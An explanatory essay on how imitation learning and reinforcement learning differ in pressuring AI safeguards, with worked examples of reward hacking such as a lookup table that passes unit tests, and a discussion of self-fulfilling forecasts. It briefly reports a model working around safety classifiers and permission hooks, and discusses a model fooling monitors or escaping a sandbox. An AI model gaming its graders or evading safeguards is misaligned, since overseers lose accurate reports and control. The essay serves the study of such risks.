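# Reinforcement learning and imitation of human text as sources of pressure on AI safeguards

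## How does learning from human text differ from learning by reward?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, get their behaviour from two main kinds of training. The first, a form of imitation learning, trains a model to predict existing text, most of it written by people. The second, reinforcement learning (RL), scores text the model produces and updates the model to make high-scoring text more likely. Developers also use checks to keep models within bounds, such as test suites that grade code and monitors that flag misconduct. In the 2010s, AI safety researchers worried that RL tends to produce behaviour that passes a check while defeating its purpose. Whether imitation carries the same risk, and how much worse RL makes it, depends on how each method changes a model.

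### Training on recorded text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the network scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Large Language Models*, a chapter of Daniel Jurafsky and James Martin's textbook on language processing, gives a toy example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the software draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. RL researchers call a model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over outputs for each input.

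Pretraining runs through enormous collections of text, mostly from the web. At each position the training software looks up the token that really came next and computes the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −log p(actual next token | all the tokens before it)

If "all" came next, the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If "that" came next, it is about 2.53. The software then adjusts the network's weights by gradient descent to lower the average loss, which means moving probability towards the tokens in the record. (Cross-entropy in general compares two whole distributions. Recorded text puts all its probability on a single token, so the other terms drop out.)

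After computing the loss at one position, the software discards the model's prediction and continues from the recorded token, a practice known as teacher forcing. The calculation therefore includes no text that the model would have written itself. The targets existed before training began, and no step evaluates whether they are good.

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text rather than answering it. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on RL, Verma (2026) gives the example of a base model that follows "What is the capital of France?" with more quiz questions, because quiz questions tend to come in batches. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this by training the model further on instructions paired with good responses. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) stress that SFT changes the training text but keeps the cross-entropy loss used in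 pretraining. SFT can also add a safeguard. Jurafsky and Martin describe work from 2024 in which mixing 500 examples of safe answers into a large instruction set substantially reduced a model's harmfulness.

Imitation seems to teach a model the form of human behaviour more easily than the judgement behind it. Verma fine-tuned a model on thousands of records of experts using a search engine, including hundreds in which the expert searched again after getting thin results. Given a real question, the model ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. This is an anecdote from one small project, but it illustrates why developers go on to train models by reward.

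### Training on scored output

One round of RL on a language model has four steps. The software samples several answers to a prompt from the current policy. A grader, which may be a test suite, a fixed rule or another model, gives each answer a number, the reward. The algorithm compares each reward with a baseline, for instance the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. Then it updates the weights so that answers above the baseline become more likely and answers below it less likely. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the basic policy-gradient update as

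Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

where θ stands for the weights, πθ for the policy, s for the prompt and a for the answer. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the weights to make that answer more likely. Ψ is a number for how good the answer was, and if it is negative the weights move the other way. Suppose four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Measured against the average of the other three, the first answer gets a Ψ of 1 and the rest get −1/3 each. (Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used algorithm, makes a closely related comparison within each group of answers.) If all four score the same, every Ψ is zero and the round teaches the model nothing. This is one reason developers usually run SFT first: a model that cannot yet produce a passable attempt gives RL nothing to work with.

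Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights θ to raise the expected reward J(θ) on answers drawn from the policy itself. Changing the weights changes how likely each answer is. Because ∇p = p ∇log p for any probability p, the gradient of J equals the expected value of R(a) · ∇θ log πθ(a | s), where R(a) is the reward. The software can estimate this gradient by sampling answers, and subtracting a suitable baseline from the reward reduces the noise in the estimate without changing its average. The reward enters the formula only as a number, and no term represents how an answer earned it.

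The appendix of *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) gives a general formula that covers both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL), so the mathematical difference between them is small. They differ in whose text supplies the contexts, where the target tokens come from and how much weight each token carries. SFT trains on recorded text, with every weight fixed at 1. RL trains on text that nobody wrote in advance, and a grader sets the weights.

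Two families of RL differ in where that grader comes from. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. The reward model then grades the policy's answers, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the policy's starting point. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check grades the answers. Lambert illustrates the difference with two prompts. An explanation of opportunity cost has no single correct wording, so it needs a learned grader. For the sum of the primes below 20, a program only has to find the number 77 in the answer. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the model's developers chose RLVR because every prompt allowed an unambiguous check, so they did not need a reward model, whose noise could obscure the training signal.

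An automatic check avoids some weaknesses of a learned reward model. As Verma puts it, flattery and padding can fool a reward model but not a program. The program can still check the wrong thing, in which case training optimises for that.

### One coding task under both methods

Lambert illustrates RLVR with a programming exercise that asks for a function fib(n) returning the nth Fibonacci number. A program earns a reward of 1 if it passes three unit tests, which require that fib(0) is 0, fib(1) is 1 and fib(10) is 55. These tests are fine as an illustration, but they are a weak check on whether a program computes Fibonacci numbers because they cover only three of infinitely many values.

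Suppose the training data for SFT contains one human solution, the textbook recursion that adds fib(n − 1) to fib(n − 2). Training on it raises the probability of each token in that program. Making the tests stricter or laxer would not change the update.

Suppose RL starts from a model that, in 100 samples, writes 60 correct programs, 39 faulty ones, and one lookup table containing only the three tested values. The correct programs and the table each earn a reward of 1, and the faulty programs earn 0. If Ψ is a sample's reward minus the average reward of the other samples, it is about 0.39 for the table and each correct program, and about −0.62 for each faulty program. RL therefore reinforces the table as strongly, per sample, as it does a correct program.

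| Program | Passes the tests | Correct for every n | Does imitation raise its probability? | Does RL raise its probability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded recursion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, when sampled |
| A loop that runs faster than the recursion | Yes | Yes | Not directly | Yes, when sampled |
| A table of 0, 1 and 55 | Yes | No | Not directly | Yes, when sampled |
| A recursion with a wrong base case | No | No | Not directly | No, it lowers it |

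The comparison includes the loop because developers use RL to get solutions like it. The loop is better than the human solution, and RL can reinforce it even though it appears nowhere in the data. The same update also rewards the table, and only a better test would distinguish the two. On a harder problem, where the model rarely produces a correct program, a table might be the only sample that passes, and the update would then favour only the table.

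The "not directly" entries need a caveat. Probabilities sum to one, so training on the recorded recursion tends to make the lookup table less likely, though not always, because of how networks generalise. And if the training data had contained lookup tables, which human programmers do write to get past tests, the model would have learned to imitate those.

### Proxies, exploits and pressure

The three unit tests are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. The lookup table is an exploit because the grader accepts it although it does not do the intended task. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploits. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y), where r* is the true value of output y on input x and r̃ is the proxy reward. The lookup table has a true value of 0 and a proxy reward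 of 1, so the gap is −1. According to the survey, reward hacking occurs when optimisation shifts probability towards outputs that score high on r̃ while r* gets worse.

Wang and colleagues cite a stricter, formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which hacking happens when optimising the proxy lowers the policy's expected performance on the true objective. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes most practical reward functions as hackable to some degree by that standard. But the strict definition can miss cases that matter for safety. Suppose training took the Fibonacci model from 60 correct programs in 100 to 90, and from one lookup table to eight. Its true performance would have improved while exploits became eight times as common. The looser sense counts those eight tables as reward hacking, so it is more useful for asking what happens to a check. Wang and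 colleagues also count reward tampering, where a system interferes with the reward signal, as reward hacking. A lookup table is a simpler exploit because it leaves the tests and the scoring untouched.

Verma reports a case that meets the strict standard. During one training run, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9% while the reward stayed at 0.50, so anyone monitoring only the reward would have missed the decline.

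A safeguard is anything that serves to keep a model's behaviour within intended limits, such as a grader, monitor, trained refusal, sandbox or permission system. Pressure is the degree to which training makes outputs that defeat a safeguard more likely. It does not imply intention. The lookup table becomes more common in the model's outputs because it scores well, whether or not the model represents the tests as an obstacle. Researchers dispute separately whether trained models come to pursue reward as a goal. Graders come under pressure first because RL optimises against them directly. A sandbox or monitor comes under pressure when getting round it helps an output to score.

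The best-known illustration dates from 2016 and involves no language model. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an RL agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players try to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle repeatedly, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the course, its score averaged 20 percent higher than that of human players.

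DeepMind (2020) explained the episode as a case of reward shaping, in which designers give intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn. Here the intermediate rewards changed which behaviour was best, so circling was the better policy for the reward the agent had. Clark and Amodei suggested several remedies, including learning from human demonstrations, since nearly all people would try to finish the course. An agent that copied those people would have raced, and would have scored lower than the one that circled in the lagoon.

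In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) found something similar in language models. They rewrote a set of classic RL safety tests as text, each with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safety. Before any further training, current models scored well on the visible reward and poorly on safety. Training them on the visible reward widened the gap. This widening fits the idea that RL adds pressure, but the initial gap shows that models can already behave this way before that training.

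### A fixed repertoire and a search

Examples like these have encouraged the general claim that imitation supplies a fixed repertoire of behaviour, while RL searches against whatever check is in place. On this view, a weak check does little harm during imitation, because nothing in the training responds to it, but a great deal of harm during RL. Verma is hopeful that a model trained by RL is no longer bounded by its demonstrators, only by "what the reward can recognize as good". The same freedom is dangerous if the reward recognizes the wrong things as good. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) trace breakthroughs and exploits to the same optimisation process. They collected 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour in machine learning, including Move 37, which broke with human convention and helped the Go program AlphaGo win its second game against Lee Sedol. They regard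 models trained with RL as exceptionally prone to hacking their objectives. Curated anecdotes can show that such behaviour happens, but not how often, or how imitation would have compared.

The contrast between learning a fixed repertoire from human text and searching for exploits through RL may be overstated on both sides. Human text records plenty of cheating, so the repertoire may already include exploits. "Search" may also overstate what RL does to a language model, because every sample comes from a policy that pretraining has already shaped. Lambert says only that RL lets models "lightly search over behavior space".

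Testing the claim on deployed systems is hard because developers train current models both ways. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) describes SFT followed by RLVR as the conventional recipe, and several leading models alternate between the two over multiple stages. Distillation also mixes the two methods. As Lambert describes it, developers run SFT on the outputs of a model that has already been through heavy RLVR, so the new model learns to imitate habits that the earlier model was rewarded for.

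Pretraining data is no longer purely human. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, lists synthetic data from other models among the training material. It also reports that the model occasionally worked around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks to finish a user's task. These and a few similar lapses made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The model could have learned this behavior from rewards for finishing tasks, or from the many engineers who have described online how they bypassed a broken hook.

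A cleaner comparison uses two models from the same family, only one of which has had RL training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites one such pair, DeepSeek-V3 and its RL-tuned variant R1-Zero. R1-Zero exploited its tasks far more often. *EvalSafetyGap* rates this as only suggestive evidence about the effects of post-training, because it comes from one model family and one test protocol.

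## Does predicting the next token leave a model anything to game?

The Fibonacci lookup table worked because code could pass the unit tests without doing what the designers wanted. In pretraining, the closest thing to a grader is the cross-entropy loss (log loss). To game it, a model would have to lower the loss by some means other than predicting the text well. There is a strong argument, based on a property of the loss and a property of the data, that ordinary pretraining offers no way to do this.

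### Why accurate prediction scores best

Suppose that after a certain passage the next token is "rain" 70% of the time and something else 30% of the time. A model that gives "rain" a probability of q has an expected loss of

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.7, and the curve bends upwards everywhere, so predicting 0.7 gives the lowest expected loss, 0.611. The expected loss rises to 0.765 for an overconfident prediction of 0.9 and to 0.693 for a noncommittal prediction of 0.5.

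A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster can get the best expected score only by reporting the true distribution. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) proves that the log score has this property when there are two outcomes, and *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) applies the same idea to language models. The 2024 paper also explains that developers settled on the log score because it requires only the probability of the text that occurred, while some other proper rules require the probability of every possible sequence, which is far too much to compute.

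By contrast, a grader might give one point for guessing the next token correctly. If the next token is "rain" 70% of the time, always guessing "rain" earns 0.7 points on average, while guessing it 70% of the time earns only 0.58. Training on that reward would push the model towards unjustified certainty.

A proper scoring rule's guarantee holds only if the forecast cannot affect the outcome. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that McCarthy stated this assumption in a 1956 paper and that most later work has kept it. Pretraining satisfies it because the text is fixed and the model is trained with teacher forcing. If training instead scored the model on text it had just written, the model could bring its loss close to zero by repeating one word forever.

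This argument applies to the average loss over all text from the same source. A model can get a lower loss than the true distribution on its training documents by memorising them, so developers also measure the loss on held-out text. Training may also fail to reach the minimum that the argument identifies.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence that pretraining brings models close to calibration. They asked models each question many times, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Across models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated. The proposed explanation is that if a model were 70% confident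 and only 60% accurate, making its favoured answers a little less likely would lower the loss, and pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement. They prove part of this argument and partly support the rest. Instruction tuning with RL and asking base models to reason step by step both broke the calibration, so RL is not the only cause.

A proper score can lose its guarantee when used as an RL reward. *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (2026) examines a model rewarded with the log score of the probability it gave to its own sampled answer. The policy-gradient update treats that reward as a fixed number, so it leaves out the part of the gradient that runs through the probability being scored.

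### Falsehoods copied from the text

Even a perfect predictor of human text can be a poor source of facts. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, coined the term imitative falsehood for a false answer that is likely given a model's training text. It documented such answers from GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, and argued that larger models could make the problem worse because they match the training text more closely.

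Recorded text is therefore a proxy for what developers want, and often a bad one. If 70% of the pages that address a question repeat a myth, the best prediction gives the myth a probability of 0.7. One could call this reward hacking under the broad definition in the survey by Wang and colleagues.

This case differs from the lookup table, though. Pretraining stops pushing the model towards the myth once its probability reaches 0.7, and going on to 0.9 would add 0.154 to the expected loss. RL with a grader that accepted only the myth would keep pushing until nearly every answer repeated it. If the pages were correct, training on them would not push a model towards the myth, and pretraining never tries out new falsehoods to see whether they score. This problem is better described as a badly chosen target than as gaming. The same holds for cheating that programmers have published, which the model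 can learn to reproduce, but only about as often as it appears in the text.

### Filters on the training data

Developers discard much of the raw web before training, using rules and classifiers that estimate quality, and these estimates are proxies too. A classifier that favours text resembling an encyclopedia will let through some nonsense written in an encyclopedic style, and the model will learn to produce it.

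In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) compare pretraining to predicting what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process that turns events in the world into training text, including scraping and filtering. On this view, a filter is part of what the model learns to predict. Hubinger and colleagues consider removing text that makes some scenario look implausible, so that the model will treat the scenario as real, but they warn that the model might instead learn to predict the filtering.

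Spammers write pages to get past filters, and developers try several filters and keep the one that gives the best benchmark results. The model has no influence on either, because filtering ends before training begins and the filter never evaluates anything the model writes.

That changes if developers sample text from the model, filter it, and train on what passes. Keeping the accepted samples and dropping the others has the same effect as giving them rewards of 1 and 0, even though the loss is still cross-entropy and developers may still call the step supervised fine-tuning. In the Fibonacci example, the lookup table was one of 61 programs that passed, so if the model learns to match those 61, the table's share rises from 1% to 1.6%. The increase is small because correct programs are common, and would be larger on a harder problem.

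### Forecasts that change what they predict

Outside pretraining, predictions often affect the outcomes they predict. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that predicts a borrower is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. The worry is older than machine learning. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later review with the same main title, the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this effect necessarily invalidated economic forecasts.

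Abram Demski used a parable about Predict-O-Matic, an imagined machine that forecasts almost anything, to explore whether it would learn to make self-fulfilling predictions.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, provide an example that makes the incentive easy to calculate. A newspaper publishes an AI forecast of the chance p of a bank run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run then becomes

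f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A forecast p is accurate if f(p) = p, which happens at the fixed points 10%, 60% and 90%. Applying log loss to the formula gives the following results.

| Published forecast of a run | Chance of a run after publication | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 9% | 0.30 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.33 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.33 |
| 97% | 94% | 0.25 |

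The score does not distinguish between a bank that is 90% likely to survive and one that is 90% likely to collapse. A forecaster can also beat every accurate forecast by exaggerating. A forecast of 97% is slightly wrong, but it makes a run so likely that the outcome becomes easy to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true distribution averaged 0.10.

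Whether training exploits this depends on which gradient it follows. The expected log score is the sum of fᵢ(p) ln pᵢ over the outcomes i. By the product rule, its gradient is

Σ fᵢ(p) ∇ln pᵢ + Σ ln pᵢ ∇fᵢ(p)

The sum with ∇ln pᵢ moves the forecast towards the outcomes that occur. The sum with ∇fᵢ moves the outcomes towards those the forecast already rates as likely, so it rewards influence. An appendix by Oesterheld and colleagues shows that ordinary gradient training on observed outcomes follows only the first sum, even when the forecast did affect the outcome. Policy-gradient RL follows both, because it tries different forecasts and reinforces the ones that scored well, whether through accuracy or influence. Developers can also reward influence indirectly if they try many training recipes and keep the one whose deployed forecasts score best, because this selection favours recipes that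 produce influential forecasts.

With a fixed archive of text, fᵢ does not depend on p, so the influence part is zero. Retraining a model on outcomes that its earlier forecasts helped to cause is an intermediate case. In the bank example, if the forecast is repeatedly updated to match the observed rate of runs, a forecast that starts at 50% falls to 10%, and one that starts at 70% rises to 90%. The higher starting point makes a run likely even though no step rewards causing one. Something similar could happen with language models as the web fills with their output and with text by people who followed their advice. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, cautions against treating performative prediction as a repackaging of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people target it. The bank example supports the distinction, because it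 shows that predictions can change their targets without anything optimising for that effect.

Hubinger and colleagues consider what a model trained on a fixed archive might do when asked about the future. Its own forecasts never affected anything in its training data, so training gave it no incentive either to account for its influence or to ignore it. In their example, a model predicts that a stock's price will fall, and the prediction triggers a sell-off that makes it come true. They worry that a capable model might favour predictions that make the world easier to predict. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, a response to the Predict-O-Matic discussion, suggests that this would not require detailed self-knowledge, because a machine might model itself only as something whose predictions tend to come true. These are conjectures about how models generalise, and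 neither source reports an experiment demonstrating the behaviour.

Better scoring rules help only in part. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs rules that remove the incentive to manipulate in a theoretical model with two outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues also find rules for two outcomes that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as desired, but they prove that no proper rule can do this in general with three or more outcomes, and language models choose among many thousands of tokens.

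Boeken and colleagues propose conditional forecasts instead. A forecast of high Covid cases may prompt social distancing and so prove wrong, but separate forecasts for "with distancing" and "without distancing" can both be right. Ordinary proper scores can still fail, since the forecaster may gain by steering people towards the option whose result is easier to predict. Accuracy may also be the wrong goal. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction is possible no matter how predictions influence the data, and shows that the accurate predictions are often undesirable, as with the 90% forecast of a bank run.

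### Planning across tokens

Pretraining also seems to offer a subtler way to game the loss. A model predicts one token at a time, but its loss is summed over many positions. Could it sacrifice accuracy at one token to do better on later ones?

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, use attention to pass information from earlier positions to later ones. If the model predicts badly at position 20, gradient descent also adjusts the computation at position 12 that fed into that prediction. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) write the total gradient as the sum of ∇θᵢ ℓⱼ over all positions j ≥ i, where ℓⱼ is the loss at position j and θᵢ stands for the weights as used at position i. The terms with j > i train the model to compute things at one position that will be useful at later ones.

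Next-token prediction does not train a model to choose words that make later text easier to predict. Under teacher forcing, a distorted prediction at position 12 raises the loss there and does not affect the loss at position 20. The only trade-off is in capacity, because computation used to predict later tokens can leave less for the current one.

That trade-off looks small in the models Wu and colleagues tested. They compared normal training with "myopic" training, which blocks gradients between positions. On an artificial task that required advance computation, the myopic models did little better than always answering zero. On ordinary text, a small GPT-2 model reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, against 5.33 for a version that could not use earlier tokens at all. So most of the useful information from earlier positions was a by-product of predicting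 the next token. Wu and colleagues call this by-product breadcrumbs, and they call computation done specifically for later use pre-caching. When a separate model supplied the information from earlier positions, so that the new model could use its computation for the current token alone, the loss fell only from 3.28 to 3.26. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters they tried.

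In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found a much larger gap on children's stories, 2.53 against 3.29, although simple grammar needed hardly any pre-caching. In Gemma 2, a Google model, they found that the internal features most useful for predicting several tokens ahead tended to be the less pre-cached ones. A model can therefore carry information that helps predict future text without having prepared it for that purpose.

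Rhyming gives clearer evidence of planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Before the model wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it", its internal representations of both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. It normally ended the line with "rabbit", but it ended with "habit" when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" representation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) similarly reports that replacing a couplet's rhyme features with those of another rhyme changed the rhyme the model produced.

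How common planning ahead appears to be depends on the test. *What's the plan?* (2026) found that all 23 models it studied chose between "a" and "an" to fit a noun they had not yet produced. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, applied a stricter test to three model families. They could read the coming rhyme from the models' internal states at the line break, but the output depended on that information only in Gemma-3-27B. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models mostly plan for the next few tokens and look further ahead when the task requires it. Pretraining may not explain all of this planning, since the steering effects in *What's the plan?* were stronger in instruction-tuned models.

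Human poets plan their rhymes, so learning to do the same can help a model predict poetry. None of these experiments shows a model giving up accuracy on one token to make later text more predictable. RL can train a model to use the same planning ability for another purpose, because it scores the complete answer and gives early tokens credit for a reward that arrives at the end.

Pretraining on a fixed archive gives a model nothing to game, though the model will copy any errors in the archive and its filters. A model can game a proxy when its own output can affect its score and training reinforces outputs that score well. This happens with forecasts if developers reward them after they have influenced events, and with filters if developers use them to select the model's own samples for further training.

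## Does imitating human text limit how capable an adversary a model can be?

How dangerous a model becomes by imitating the lies, scams and test-dodging in human text depends partly on whether it can do these things better than people can. One reassuring argument is that it cannot, because a perfect imitator attempts the deceptions and exploits that people have written down, as often and as skilfully as the context implies. Defenders can read the same text, so they already know these methods. On this view, a safeguard that stops capable people will also stop the model.

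### An exact version of the ceiling

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this claim in *Transcendence*. They imagine several experts who answer the same range of questions, and a model that perfectly learns the mixture of their answers. For each question, the probability that the model gives a particular answer is the average of the experts' probabilities of giving it. Expected reward is linear in these probabilities, so the model's expected reward is the average of the experts' and cannot exceed the best expert's.

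The theorem holds for any reward, including the chance of fooling a monitor. Suppose three writers would fool a monitor 5%, 10% and 60% of the time. A perfect imitator of an equal mix of the three would fool it 25% of the time. If the context makes clear that the best of the three is writing, the imitator's rate rises to 60%, which is the maximum it can reach.

The proof requires that whoever runs the model sample answers at exactly the probabilities it learned, and that the experts all write about the same things. Both conditions can fail without any reinforcement learning. Perfect imitation is also an idealisation, and a model may need to learn more than any of the writers knew to approach it.

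### Predicting a writer and being one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, made this last point in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He suggests that the web probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes. The author of the line "2021, 43, 47" could choose 43 and 47 and multiply them, but a model reading from left to right sees 2021 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. If the model ignores the product and spreads its guess evenly over the 25 primes below 100, its log loss on the next number is ln 25, or about 3.2. If it can factor, the loss is close to zero. Training therefore favours the ability to factor, which the author didn't need to write the list.

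Another of Yudkowsky's examples, password hashing, bears directly on security. A hash function turns a password into a string that is hard to reverse, and websites store this hash so that a thief who copies the file does not get the password. Anyone who starts with a password can compute its hash and write down the pair, but a model that sees only the hash would have to crack it to predict the password. Much ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write. A scientist writing a results section only reports what the experiment found, while a model predicting the result needs some grasp of the thing under study.

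Yudkowsky concedes that GPT models will not factor large numbers this way. The examples show that the loss keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability, but not how far a real network will get. One reviewer on the forum objected that the title describes what trained models are, while the arguments only describe the task that trains them. That seems right, but the narrower claim about the task is enough to refute the idea that models must stop at human level because humans wrote the data.

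This argument is weaker evidence that a pure imitator would be a dangerous adversary. Yudkowsky compares a predictor to an actress who knows a person well enough to play that person's mistakes without being prone to them herself. If the comparison holds, a superb predictor that continues a clumsy hacker's forum post will write a clumsy hack. Its extra ability appears in the output only where continuing the document requires it, as in the list of primes, or where later training teaches the model to use it.

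### Cancelling out mistakes

Zhang and colleagues found a simpler way around their own theorem by changing how the software samples from the model. A setting called temperature controls how closely sampling follows the learned probabilities. At a temperature of 1, sampling follows them exactly. Lower values favour the options that are already likely, and near zero the software almost always picks the most likely one.

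Suppose three chess players each find the right move in some position 40% of the time and otherwise make a blunder, a different one for each player. A model that imitates all three gives the right move a probability of 40% and each blunder 20%. At a temperature of 1, it plays no better than they do. At a temperature near zero, it plays the right move every time, because each blunder is less likely than the right move. But if all three players make the same blunder, the model gives that blunder a probability of 60%, and lowering the temperature makes it blunder every time.

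To test this, Zhang and colleagues took roughly a billion human games from the chess site Lichess and trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the game records one character at a time. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models did not see the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three difficulty levels. With the sampling temperature at 0.001, the first two models reached ratings of around 1500, well above anyone whose games they had learned from.

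The gain came mostly from a minority of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This pattern would be expected if the vote was preventing occasional blunders. The model's agreement with Stockfish's top move rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

The third model did not surpass 1500. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity, since the moves in its training games varied less in common positions. Averaging many weak players approximates a decent one, but averaging decent players may not produce a master. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can devise solutions that a human expert could not.

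Sampling at a low temperature can make exploits rarer or better executed. In the Fibonacci example, where one program in 100 was a lookup table, it would make lookup tables even rarer because it favors more common answers. But if a prompt makes an attack the likely continuation, a low temperature could produce an attack with fewer mistakes than most of the people who described one would make.

### Pooling what specialists know

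Real writers do not all write about the same things, and this also undermines the theorem. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extended the analysis to experts with different subjects. For a model to beat both of two experts a and b without any change of temperature, they show that it must be the case that

E[(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)] > 0

Here rₐ and r_b are the experts' expected rewards on a given question, and gₐ and g_b are the probabilities that each expert is the one writing about it. In words, the expert who writes more about a topic must tend to know more about it. Lawyers write most of the text about law, so a model that copies whoever usually writes on a subject can be both a passable lawyer and a passable cryptographer.

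Abreu and colleagues tested this with invented facts about fictional people and places, which could not have appeared in the pretraining data. They simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest, then fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs written as if by these experts. With 100 experts who each knew a random 20% of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. In another experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in certain subjects. The model scored nearly perfectly when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

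Questions that no single expert could answer were harder. One expert might know who founded a company and another where that person was born, but neither alone could say where the company's founder was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on the separate facts, along with 80,000 examples of linked facts that a single expert did know. The model answered 34% of the questions that required two experts, compared with 20% for a method that exploited simple statistical shortcuts. Rephrasing the training paragraphs in varied ways raised this to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%.

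This matters for safeguards because defenders often plan for a particular kind of attacker. Escaping a sandbox might require knowing about an operating-system bug, the format of a log file and the habits of the people who review it. All of that could be public without any one person knowing it all. A model can also make more attempts than a person. Someone with time for ten independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. Unless something limits the number of tries, a model could make 1,000 such attempts and would almost certainly succeed.

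So the claim that a model cannot outdo the people it learned from is wrong, or at least needs heavy qualification. These experiments don't rule out the weaker claim that imitation limits a model to what people already know, because in all of them the model recovered or combined existing human knowledge. Abreu and colleagues also note that their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills.

### What nobody has written down

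In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the leading reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) make that missing ability central to their case against relying on human data. They accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but think it probably cannot reach superhuman intelligence across many important subjects, because new theorems and technologies are not in the data. For example, an agent trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events through spirits. People got past such ideas by testing them against the world, and Silver and Sutton argue that without such tests an agent becomes an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

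Silver and Sutton's main example of an alternative to imitation is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then used reinforcement learning to generate 100 million more by interacting with a proof-checking program. Silver and Sutton apply the same reasoning to human graders, since an agent cannot learn a strategy whose value its raters don't recognize. They prefer to base rewards on measured results such as exam scores or the strength of a material.

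If they are right, a model trained only to imitate human text might combine known tricks very well and still not invent a new kind of exploit, while a model trained on results would not have that limitation. AlphaProof is better evidence for the second claim than for the first, because it shows that training on results can go beyond the human examples, but not that a much larger imitator would have failed.

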